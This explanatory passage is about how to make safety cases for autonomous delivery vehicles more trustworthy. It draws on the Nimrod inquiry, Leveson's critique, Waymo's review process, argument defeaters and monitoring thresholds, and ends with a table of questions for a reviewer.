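In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying had undermined the work of preparing it.

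Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, considers this a general problem because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. The Nimrod is a single case and doesn't show that other methods work better. A manufacturer that certifies its own car has the same incentive to find it safe, and may disclose less than one that writes a safety case. Still, Leveson's objection is hard to dismiss when a company writes its safety case after announcing a launch date.

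One reply is independent review. At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop the approval methods write the safety case, the owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and another reviewer, who is also internal according to Favarò and colleagues, looks for bias. This protects against an engineer's attachment to their own work, but much less against an interest that the whole company shares.

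Another approach is to write objections into the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides templates for "argument defeaters", or specific reasons a claim might be false, and its authors held workshops with outside experts to discuss them. For the claim about red-light runners, a defeater might be that every staged car approached from the left. The company must then answer the objection with evidence or list it as an open doubt. Defeaters work best if the people who write them gain nothing from the launch.

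Indicators can also force the company to reconsider its safety case after launch. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring that checks whether vehicles meet the metrics used to approve them. The delivery company's case assumes that its vehicles encounter about 7.6 red-light runners a month. If the assumption is right, the chance of encountering 15 or more in any given month is only about 1 percent, so the company could commit in advance to reopening the case if the count reaches 15. The review would then not have to wait for an injury, and a manager who still believes the original argument couldn't delay it.

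### Questions for a reviewer

The reviewer needs the authority to delay the launch, and should agree with the company on the stopping answers before seeing the results.

| Question | Answer that should stop the deployment |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the top claim, and where does it apply? | The planned service includes roads, weather or speeds outside the claim |
| Did the company test the software it will release? | It tested an earlier version and can't show that the changes are harmless |
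| Who set the pass marks, and when? | The team set or loosened them after seeing the results |
| What is the strongest reason to think the claim is false? | Nobody has written one down, or a serious one has no answer |
| What happens if a sensor is jammed or a key is stolen? | The case assumes that it won't happen |
| Which failures could affect all 100 vehicles at once? | The company can't stop or restrict the whole fleet quickly and safely |
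| Does a vehicle stay still when somebody may be underneath? | It moved in any test, or nobody tested it |
| What would make the company withdraw its approval? | Nothing short of a serious injury |
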